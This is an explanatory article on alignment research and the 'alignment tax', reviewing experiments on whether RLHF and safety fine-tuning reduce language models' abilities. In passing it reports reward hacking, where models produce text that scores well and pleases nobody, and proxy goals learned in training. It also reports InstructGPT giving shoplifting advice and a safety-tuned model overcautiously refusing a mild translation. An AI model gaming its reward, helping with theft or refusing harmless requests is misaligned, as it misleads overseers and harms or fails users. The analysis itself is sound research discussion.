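# Is AI alignment research adequate, and does safety training make models less capable?

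## What alignment research is and what an alignment tax is

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, without unintended harmful behaviour. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics say that the field is too small and too slow to keep up with improvements in AI systems, and that its training methods make models less capable or less helpful. An aligned system may be less capable than an unaligned alternative and take more money and time to build. Researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax.

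A person can believe both that alignment research is inadequate and that safety training makes models less capable, but the two complaints need different evidence. The first depends on how much research is done and what it achieves, and the second on how a particular kind of training affects a particular model. Both are hard to judge without knowing how developers make an assistant.

### How developers make an assistant

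Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run a vast amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, called such models difficult to wrangle because "they aren't trying to help you".

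Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual order. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting examples of the answers it wants and training the model to reproduce them. Next, people pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

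The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard can end up producing strange text that scores well and pleases nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was loses 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23 points of reward.

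*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a β between 0.05 and 0.3 for most purposes, arguing that a lower value reduces the loss of ability but may sacrifice safety. This is probably too simple, because a lower β also lets the model drift further from the weights that carried its earlier skills. Losing skills through this drift, known as forgetting, is one of the main ways post-training could damage a model.

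Recent models are trained further to become reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, and training rewards the correct attempts. Models already have some ability to reason step by step after ordinary pretraining, as *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) points out, and reinforcement learning amplifies it. How much it adds beyond that seems to depend on the earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, used artificial reasoning problems so that the researchers could control everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced real gains only when pretraining had left room for them and the training problems were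 at the edge of what the model could do. The researchers also tried mid-training, which is further text prediction on chosen material before reinforcement learning. For the same computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.

Safety training is the part of this process meant to stop harmful answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. According to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), most developers do it after pretraining, with the same tools they use for everything else (SFT, then training on preferences). The paper proposes doing it earlier and mixing safety examples with ordinary ones in a shared format. Another option is to delete unsafe text from the pretraining data, but *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* warns that this can impoverish the model and leave it unable to handle unsafe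 requests.

Developers' public descriptions rarely separate these ingredients. On its Transparency Hub page for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes pretraining for language ability and then "substantial post-training" to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the company's constitution, which sets out the values the model should follow. Because helpfulness and safety come out of the same process, it is hard for an outsider to measure the safety part's effect on capability.

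### What alignment research adds, and three senses of "adequate"

RLHF is a product of alignment research, so the field has already shaped every major assistant. Its remaining problems are harder. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), a talk by a researcher who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, divides them into two. Outer alignment means designing an objective that rewards the behaviour people want. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective and not something that merely coincided with it during training. A common example is a maze-solving program whose practice mazes all have a red arrow at the exit. The program may learn to find arrows, and nobody will notice until the arrow is somewhere else. Christiano also distinguishes alignment from competence. He defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want, and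 such a system can still fail through ignorance.

Whether all this work is adequate depends on what "adequate" means, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

"Adequate" can mean that alignment research has enough researchers, money, computing power and time, given how fast AI systems improve. These inputs don't determine whether the research succeeds, because a large field could still be working on the wrong problems and a small one could succeed by luck.

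"Adequate" can also mean that today's models behave well enough, judged by how often they deceive users, help with crimes or take actions nobody asked for. Developers measure this. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical report that accompanies its release), Anthropic calls it "our most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour. That compares the model with its predecessors, but doesn't establish whether it behaves well enough for the ways people use it.

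The most demanding meaning is enough evidence to justify trusting models more capable than any that exist now. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved only if people can, among other things, get a significant portion of the benefits that superintelligent AI agents could bring. Good results today may not carry over to stronger models. Leike expected existing techniques to stop working at some point because people would struggle to evaluate what the models produce, and RLHF depends on people being able to tell better answers from worse ones. A record without failures is also weak evidence when failures are rare and severe. The 2022 blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that if a system works 99% of the time and fails badly in the other 1%, the fact that the 1% hasn't happened yet doesn't show that it was right not to prepare for it.

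### Where the idea of a tax came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the idea of an alignment tax before it had that name. His piece on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, is dated 22 February 2017 and is the earliest work in the reading list of the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the alignment tax. It compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time, or two years more, whichever is less.

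Yudkowsky's reasons were mostly comparisons with other engineering, like space probes that nobody can repair after launch or NASA software written at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also listed work that only the careful project would do, such as building tools to inspect the system, rejecting convenient components that nobody understands, and stopping to find the cause of a strange result instead of patching it. The comparisons are a fair reason to expect some delay, but they don't show how much. He thought the 50% minimum was obvious and didn't derive it.

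Christiano coined the term "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists its first recorded use as a talk he gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and saw two ways of dealing with it. Companies or governments can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned, though whether rivals in a race would do so is a question for economic models of competition. Or researchers can reduce the tax, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they compete with the rest, or by finding aligned versions of the algorithms that everyone already uses. Nearly all the experiments on language models take the last approach.

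The encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only options are to deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. The entry places the likely tax somewhere between these extremes.

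The tax may also be negative, however. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the entry's lower limit of zero and argues that alignment could make a system better than the unaligned alternative, which some researchers call an alignment bonus. In *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the history of the car shows how there could be a bonus at one time and a tax at another. Stopping early cars from exploding was part of making them useful at all, but later safety features made driving less pleasant. If AI follows the same course, a bonus measured on today's models is poor evidence about the tax on later ones.

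### Three taxes

By 2022 companies were selling aligned language models, and Leike divided the alignment tax according to whom it affects and when. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, published earlier by the research group AI Impacts, had made a similar division into performance, cost and date.

A performance tax is a loss of ability or usefulness compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike defined it separately for each capability. If the unaligned model scores Z on a task and the aligned model scores less, there is a performance tax on that task. A single round of training can therefore make a model worse at one skill and better at another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested models at different strengths of alignment. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 in Qwen2.5-7B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2 to 65.5, but raised its score on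 TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 56.4 to 61.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics score fell by only about two points. The paper describes the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which is more accurate for Llama than for Qwen.

Leike also proposed converting the loss into computing cost, by asking how much extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (His other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, he puts at 40%; counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%.)

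Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback that go into aligning a model. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used RLHF model, these came to 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that sum doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the cost of a larger one. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit for release. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, it had fallen to about three because the team could reuse code and data.

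Which tax matters most depends on the use. In a market where customers switch easily, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He was much less concerned about AI systems that do alignment research. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. A developer could afford this, but a long delay might leave the research behind the systems it is about.

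### The baseline problem

Researchers measure a performance tax by comparing the aligned model with a second model, and the result depends on which of several candidates they choose. Suppose an aligned assistant scores 70 on a mathematics test. The base model it was trained from scores 60, because it often strays from the question instead of answering it. A helpful-only version, which had the same training in helpfulness but no safety training, scores 74. Alignment then appears as a 10-point gain over the base model or a 4-point loss relative to the helpful-only version, and both figures are correct.

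Real comparisons use different baselines. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared base models with their chat versions on specialist knowledge and found that the base models generally did better, most clearly for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. That loss reflects everything done after pretraining, not just safety training. Leike also used the base model as his baseline, but he found a large bonus in usefulness. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, even though InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports some results for a helpful-only version, which is a much closer comparison for isolating the effect of safety training.

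An even closer comparison is between two products that share the same weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is the model Mythos 5 with added safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate models that check for dangerous requests or answers and block them. Fable's scores roughly match those of Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger, and fall to about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they do. The safeguards therefore lower Fable's performance relative to Mythos in a few fields, such as cybersecurity and biology, but a customer moving up from Opus 4.8 would see no loss in any field.

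The choice of baseline also separates the claim that RLHF lowers ability from the claim that safety training does. People often confuse the two, but developers can use RLHF to make a model more helpful, more cautious or more cheerful, and they can pursue safety without it through SFT, mid-training or an external filter. A result about one therefore may not apply to the other. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, and trained it further on people's preferences about helpfulness alone. Its average score on five tests of general ability dropped by 5.35 points. They call this loss an alignment tax, which fits the broad definition even though the added training didn't target safety.

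*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the more sceptical view that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, so calling its side effects a "tax" is a category error. That goes too far for present-day assistants, which learn to refuse many harmful requests through this kind of training, but it is a reasonable worry about how well RLHF would work on much stronger systems. A researcher could test the claim about safety directly by training two copies of one model on the same data, adding safety examples for only one of them, and comparing their scores.

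## Experiments on training from human feedback: does general ability fall?

The first of these experiments, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), relied mainly on a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers compared the scores of Anthropic's models with and without this prompt before each question.

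Small models did significantly worse with the prompt on two tests of writing Python functions, presumably because it confused them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights) did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. That loss is hard to interpret because changing the format of the questions affected scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions than a prompt might make models less capable.

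### InstructGPT

RLHF is a stronger intervention, and the first large test of it did find losses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI made InstructGPT out of GPT-3, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors supplied the example answers and the rankings, and reinforcement learning ran on about 31,000 prompts from customers. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter versions on four public tests, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

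| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last two columns differ by one term in the training objective. Both versions maximised the usual reward minus the KL penalty. OpenAI set β at only 0.02, so the penalty held the model weakly to its behaviour after SFT. The version with the pretraining mix also had the term

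γ · average of [ log π(z) ]

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and π(z) is the probability that the model gives to it.

This term measures ordinary text prediction and grows when the model gives real text a higher probability. Its weight, γ, is 27.8 in the final InstructGPT models and zero in the plain RLHF versions. When the term is included, the model continues to train on its pretraining task while it learns to produce responses the contractors prefer.

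With worked examples in the prompt, the mix eliminated the loss on SQuAD, turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain, and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without worked examples, it did less well, leaving SQuAD and translation scores both about 4.5 points below GPT-3's. On DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the mix raised the score only from 13.1 with plain RLHF to 15.2.

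Some of the damage on DROP may not be a loss of ability at all. The SFT model also did badly on it without examples (15.8), yet slightly beat GPT-3 once it had seen a few. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks for a correct reply, and the worked examples show it what format to use. This can't explain everything, because plain RLHF lost ground on DROP even with examples. (The RLHF runs also started from a shorter round of SFT than the one in the table, so the columns aren't successive stages of a single model.)

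Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler fix on their smallest model. They strengthened the KL penalty by raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward fell substantially. The losses probably remained because the penalty compares the new model with the old one only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

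InstructGPT's losses in ability came from training on human preferences, and refusing harmful requests had very little to do with them. When contractors ranked answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model followed harmful instructions in most cases. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested wrapping food in foil and switching bar codes.

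The performance losses were also on tasks that customers wanted less often. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

The paper also measures part of the development tax. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). SFT took 4.9 and RLHF with the pretraining mix took 60, so together they added about 1.8% to the pretraining compute. That figure leaves out the contractors' pay, the researchers' time and all the experimental runs, which probably explains why Leike's guess for the same model was as high as 5–20%. Including the pretraining mix doubled the length of the RLHF run, so OpenAI in effect reduced the performance tax by increasing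 the development tax.

### Whether larger models lose less

Anthropic's first RLHF experiments had much more encouraging results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, without mixing in pretraining data. Their small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'" on tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it did. The one exception was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For large models, the researchers answered the question of whether alignment training compromises ability with "an almost-categorical no".

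Programming followed the same pattern. The researchers applied ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the human feedback, to models that had extra training on Python. RLHF made small models worse at writing functions and large ones better. The improvement was modest, and putting a few code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. So RLHF probably made the large models better at following instructions, which a good prompt could also do, rather than giving them a new ability to program.

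Because the training included harmlessness, this experiment comes closer than InstructGPT to testing whether safety training reduces ability. But its baseline was still the raw model, so a gain from the helpfulness training could hide a loss from the harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues found that the two aims conflict. Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored worse than chance on the other. The conflict was milder in larger models. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, and the largest's by only 1.5%.

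Small models may lose more ability because they are more prone to forgetting. The paper cites earlier findings that larger networks forget much less, but it also mentions two more mundane explanations. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited those models better. The multiple-choice questions also listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

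InstructGPT's results don't fit the pattern. On SQuAD with worked examples, plain RLHF lowered the scores of the three GPT-3 models by 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points, from smallest to largest. On translation, it lowered them by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4. The largest model lost most on both, and it was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results. In most of Anthropic's tests, a model chooses among given answers or supplies a single word, while in SQuAD and translation it has to write the answer out. TriviaQA also requires a written answer, and it is the test on which the large Anthropic models failed to improve. The two companies also used different data and training procedures, so this comparison can't settle the matter, but the two papers together don't support the claim that large models lose no ability.

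### How the loss builds up, and why averaging helps

Both companies compared finished models with raw ones. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, instead tracked the loss of ability during training. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and public pretraining data, to follow instructions. This instruction-tuned model was their baseline, so any later loss was due to the preference training alone. They then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers.

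As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax pronounced and plot test scores against reward. This seems the right way to report the tax, because its size depends on how far training goes. A researcher who stopped early would have reported a gain in common sense. OpenAI saw something similar when it trained its smallest InstructGPT model for twice as long as usual. Even with the pretraining mix, the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

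The best remedy they found was to average the weights of the models from before and after RLHF. If θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

with α between 0 and 1. An α of 0.5 puts every weight halfway between its old and new values. This needs no further training. For a given reward, it preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. A stronger KL penalty did reduce the forgetting somewhat, which is evidence against the advice that a lower β protects ability, but averaging was much more effective.

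Averaging also did better than replaying pretraining data, the method behind InstructGPT's mix, on two of three groups of tests. According to the detailed results, averaging won on common sense and translation and lost on reading comprehension. (The paper's introduction names reading comprehension and translation as the wins, so one of the two passages must be wrong.)

Replay's worse result is surprising, since replay gives the model extra data. The paper's explanation is that the replayed sample was tiny. Even at four times the volume of the RLHF data, it covered about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used in pretraining, by the paper's count. The data sizes in its appendix imply about 0.13%, which doesn't change the argument. A sample that small may contain almost nothing about some skills, whereas the old weights still carry all of them.

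That explains why averaging preserves old skills, but not why it can sometimes beat both of the models that go into it. For this the researchers used a simplified model. Suppose two networks do similar tasks, and each relies on n clues, of which they share m. Each clue misleads with probability p. The accuracy of one network then rises with

(1 − p) · √n

and the accuracy of their average rises with

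(1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + m)

If the networks share every clue, m equals n and the two expressions are the same, so averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the average is as good as a single network with 2n clues. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging also gains nothing.

The mathematics describes a classifier with one layer, so it is only an analogy for a language model. It suggests that averaging should help most in the layers nearest the input, because they deal with things like the meanings of words, which matter for every task. To test this, the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, and both the reward and the test scores went up. Averaging also gave a good trade-off on a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

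### Open models since 2024

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published recipe for post-training, tested the effect of safety data alone, which none of the experiments above did. The team repeated SFT with only the safety examples removed. Most skills stayed roughly the same, and only the safety score changed much. The report calls the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that the two hardly affect each other. This is the most direct evidence so far that safety examples need not reduce ability, although it covers only the SFT stage and one set of examples.

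The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 3, later released the Olmo 3 models with all their training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reported that the reasoning version improved at each stage of post-training, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. From the 32-billion-parameter base model to the finished Olmo 3.1 Think, scores rose from 43.8 to 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.6 to 88.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the finished model scored 86.4, higher than the base model scored on any of the test's four parts.

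These gains don't measure the effect of alignment, because the base and finished scores come from different test suites and the finished model can write out long working before it answers. Still, the figures don't show the drop in general skills that InstructGPT had after post-training. Separate experiments are needed to tell whether safety training harms reasoning models in particular.

One reason may be that post-training data now includes many mathematics problems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of data from the Olmo 3 recipe, which has 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Well over 200,000 of the SFT examples are mathematics problems, while about 11,000, or half a percent, come from CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets. A model that keeps training on mathematics throughout post-training is much less likely to forget it than one trained only on contractors'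 preferences.

Other researchers have since measured how safe Olmo 3 was at each training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate was 3.0% for the version that answers directly and 8.9% for the reasoning version. DPO raised both rates, and reinforcement learning then lowered them to 3.9% and 7.6%. On a second test, AILuminate, the direct version's rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training.

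The model therefore gained nearly all its safety during SFT, the stage at which the Tülu 3 team could remove the safety data without much effect on other skills. Its safety then fell slightly in the later stages, while the developers were improving its abilities. If there is a trade-off here, ability training seems to reduce safety, whereas the usual complaint is that safety training reduces ability. This evidence is only suggestive, because the stages differ in many ways besides how much safety data they contain.

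Two controlled experiments from 2026 on very small models give mixed results. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed examples that made models less safe from ordinary post-training data. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of an automated attack called GCG fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. The model's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 19.8 to 22.4, and its score for following instructions rose from 37.2 to 46.1. As a control, deleting examples at random raised the same two scores to 21.3 and 45.2 without making the model any safer. The safety filtering therefore caused no visible loss of ability, but most of the gain in ability had nothing to do with safety.

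*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) did find a drop in general ability. The researchers gave one group of small models safety text near the end of pretraining and another group ordinary web text, then put both through the same later stages of training. The safety group averaged 40.2 on four tests and the web group 41.1. The difference is probably real, since it is larger than the variation between repeated runs. But some of it may come from the safety group seeing less web text, in which case many other specialised texts would have had the same effect.

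The experiments suggest that loss of general ability depends more on how narrow the training is than on whether it aims at safety. Plain RLHF on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at translation, and training OpenLLaMA on a single preference dataset made it worse at reading comprehension. Such losses still occur, as in the 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the training was also narrow and used preferences about helpfulness alone. When developers mix safety examples into broad training on mathematics, code and conversation, the loss is small or too small to detect. This is an interpretation, because no experiment here varied breadth and safety separately, but it fits both OpenAI's results with the pretraining mix and the newer results.

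### From small models to frontier models

Apart from the 2022 work at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of these results come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how much they apply to the most widely used systems. They are still good evidence about mechanisms. If narrow training makes a small model forget a skill, and averaging its weights restores it, then forgetting is real and at least partly reversible. A result from a small model can also refute a general claim, and the Tülu 3 result is evidence against the claim that safety data always reduces ability.

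Small models are much worse evidence about the size of the tax. Bai and colleagues found a severe tax in their small models but a bonus in their large ones, and warned that naive extrapolation from small models could mislead alignment researchers. InstructGPT's losses were greatest in its largest model, so extrapolation could also underestimate the tax. Small models also lack some skills entirely. Both groups of models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* scored about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. Safety training can't remove knowledge a model never had, so an experiment on such a model would miss a loss of knowledge in a larger one.

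Frontier models also go through far more reinforcement learning than InstructGPT did. Their developers want them to behave safely over long tasks with tools, which a model with a billion parameters can barely attempt. Few organisations besides the frontier developers could afford to train a second copy of a frontier model just to measure the alignment tax.

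## Experiments on reasoning models: does safety training make them reason worse?

Reasoning models may lose more capability from safety training than the models in earlier experiments. Much of their skill at mathematics depends on writing out their reasoning at length, checking it and starting again, and training on short refusals could weaken that habit.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models safer with little apparent loss of reasoning and even some gains. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to check this result in *Safety Tax*, the source of the term "safety tax".

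Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, by supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, going through them five times. They made one version with their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which the thinking before each refusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" They made another with examples from the SafeChain dataset, in which several paragraphs of thinking about the request come before the refusal.

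The researchers tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). To test safety, they gave each model 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection and had a moderation model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers it judged harmful.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
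|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 5 of 30 | 40.40% | 65.2% | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 12 of 30 | 58.59% | 91.6% | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 9 of 30 | 51.52% | 87.4% | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 4 of 30 | 35.35% | 48.8% | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training raised the average by 22.6 points. SafeChain then took away 7.1 points and DirectRefusal 30.9.

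The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, so getting three fewer AIME problems right accounts for almost half of the SafeChain version's drop. If every question counted equally, its score would fall from 80.5% to 75.3%. The AIME result alone could be luck, but the model also got 14 fewer questions right on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH500, so the loss is probably real. The DirectRefusal version got 214 fewer MATH500 problems right, so its loss is undoubtedly real.

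The measured effect of safety training depends heavily on the baseline. The SafeChain version reasons 7.1 points worse than s1.1-32B but 15.6 points better than Qwen-32B-instruct. (Huang and colleagues call Qwen-32B-instruct the "base model", although it is already an assistant with some safety training.) The DirectRefusal version reasons worse than both. The baseline also matters for safety. SafeChain halved the reasoning model's harmful score, but left it nearly twice as high as Qwen-32B-instruct's. A developer who trained Qwen-32B-instruct to reason and then applied SafeChain would end up with a model that reasons better but is less safe than the original.

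The harmful score also includes some fairly mild answers. One of the paper's examples of a harmful request is a question about what the "f word" is in Spanish. The DirectRefusal version declines to translate the word, which counts as safer, though many people would call it unhelpful.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues concluded that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. They limited this conclusion to the procedure they tested, in which safety training is a separate last stage, and warned that reinforcement learning might give different results. These limits disappeared as the idea spread. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a phenomenon in which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which is a stronger claim than the original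 experiment supports.

DirectRefusal trained the model both to refuse harmful requests and to think for only one short sentence, which it trained on 5,000 times over five passes. A model that has learned to stop thinking after one sentence will probably do badly at competition mathematics, whatever the sentence is about. The AIME result fits this explanation, since the DirectRefusal version solved about as many problems as the assistant that had never had reasoning training. Huang and colleagues didn't run a control that could have separated the two effects, such as training on 1,000 harmless questions with one sentence of thinking and a normal answer.

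*SafeChain* comes closest to such a control. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, R1-7B, on the same 40,000 requests in two ways. Training on long-thinking answers from a larger reasoning model barely changed its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 39.6%. Training on plain answers from GPT-3.5 lowered the score to 14.5%. This suggests that the form of the answers matters a lot, although the two sets also came from different models. But the plain answers made the model much safer. It responded safely to 95.2% of the harmful requests in a test called StrongREJECT, compared with 53.4% after the long-thinking answers and 36.4% before any safety training. The data that preserved reasoning therefore improved safety less, which is some evidence for a trade-off.

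Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on two more reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points and nearly eliminated their harmful answers. The SafeChain results were much less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPQA fell from 55.56% to 54.55%, a difference of two questions out of 198, while the harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the answers were close to what this model would have written.

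After safety fine-tuning, LIMO-32B answered 16 fewer questions correctly, and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. The model reasoned worse without becoming safer, so a trade-off between reasoning and safety doesn't explain the loss. It seems more likely that the fine-tuning did some general damage, as narrow training did to the older models.

### The dispute over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues said that their results contradicted those of Jiang and colleagues, but the two groups used SafeChain very differently. Jiang and colleagues trained on all 40,000 examples, more than half of them harmless requests with helpful answers. Huang and colleagues picked 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests. They also made five passes through the data instead of two, used a learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) five times as high, and trained models with 32 billion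 parameters rather than 7 or 8 billion. Both results could therefore be correct. Light training on mixed data may weaken reasoning only a little, while more intensive training on refusals alone weakens it more.

The gains that Jiang and colleagues reported are less convincing. After safety training, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 13 AIME competition problems, up from 5, but their 7-billion-parameter model solved 10, down from 12. There is no obvious reason why safety training would help only one of the models, so chance or some quirk of the testing is a better explanation.

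Jiang and colleagues also found that R1-7B improved from 39.0% to 63.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. But Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, later measured the same model at 89.6% without safety training. Jiang and colleagues had penalized repeated text in their programming tests, which may have lowered the original model's score. The GPT-3.5 answers also raised the HumanEval score, to 62.2%, even though they badly damaged performance on LiveCodeBench. The increase is therefore weak evidence of SafeChain's effect on reasoning.

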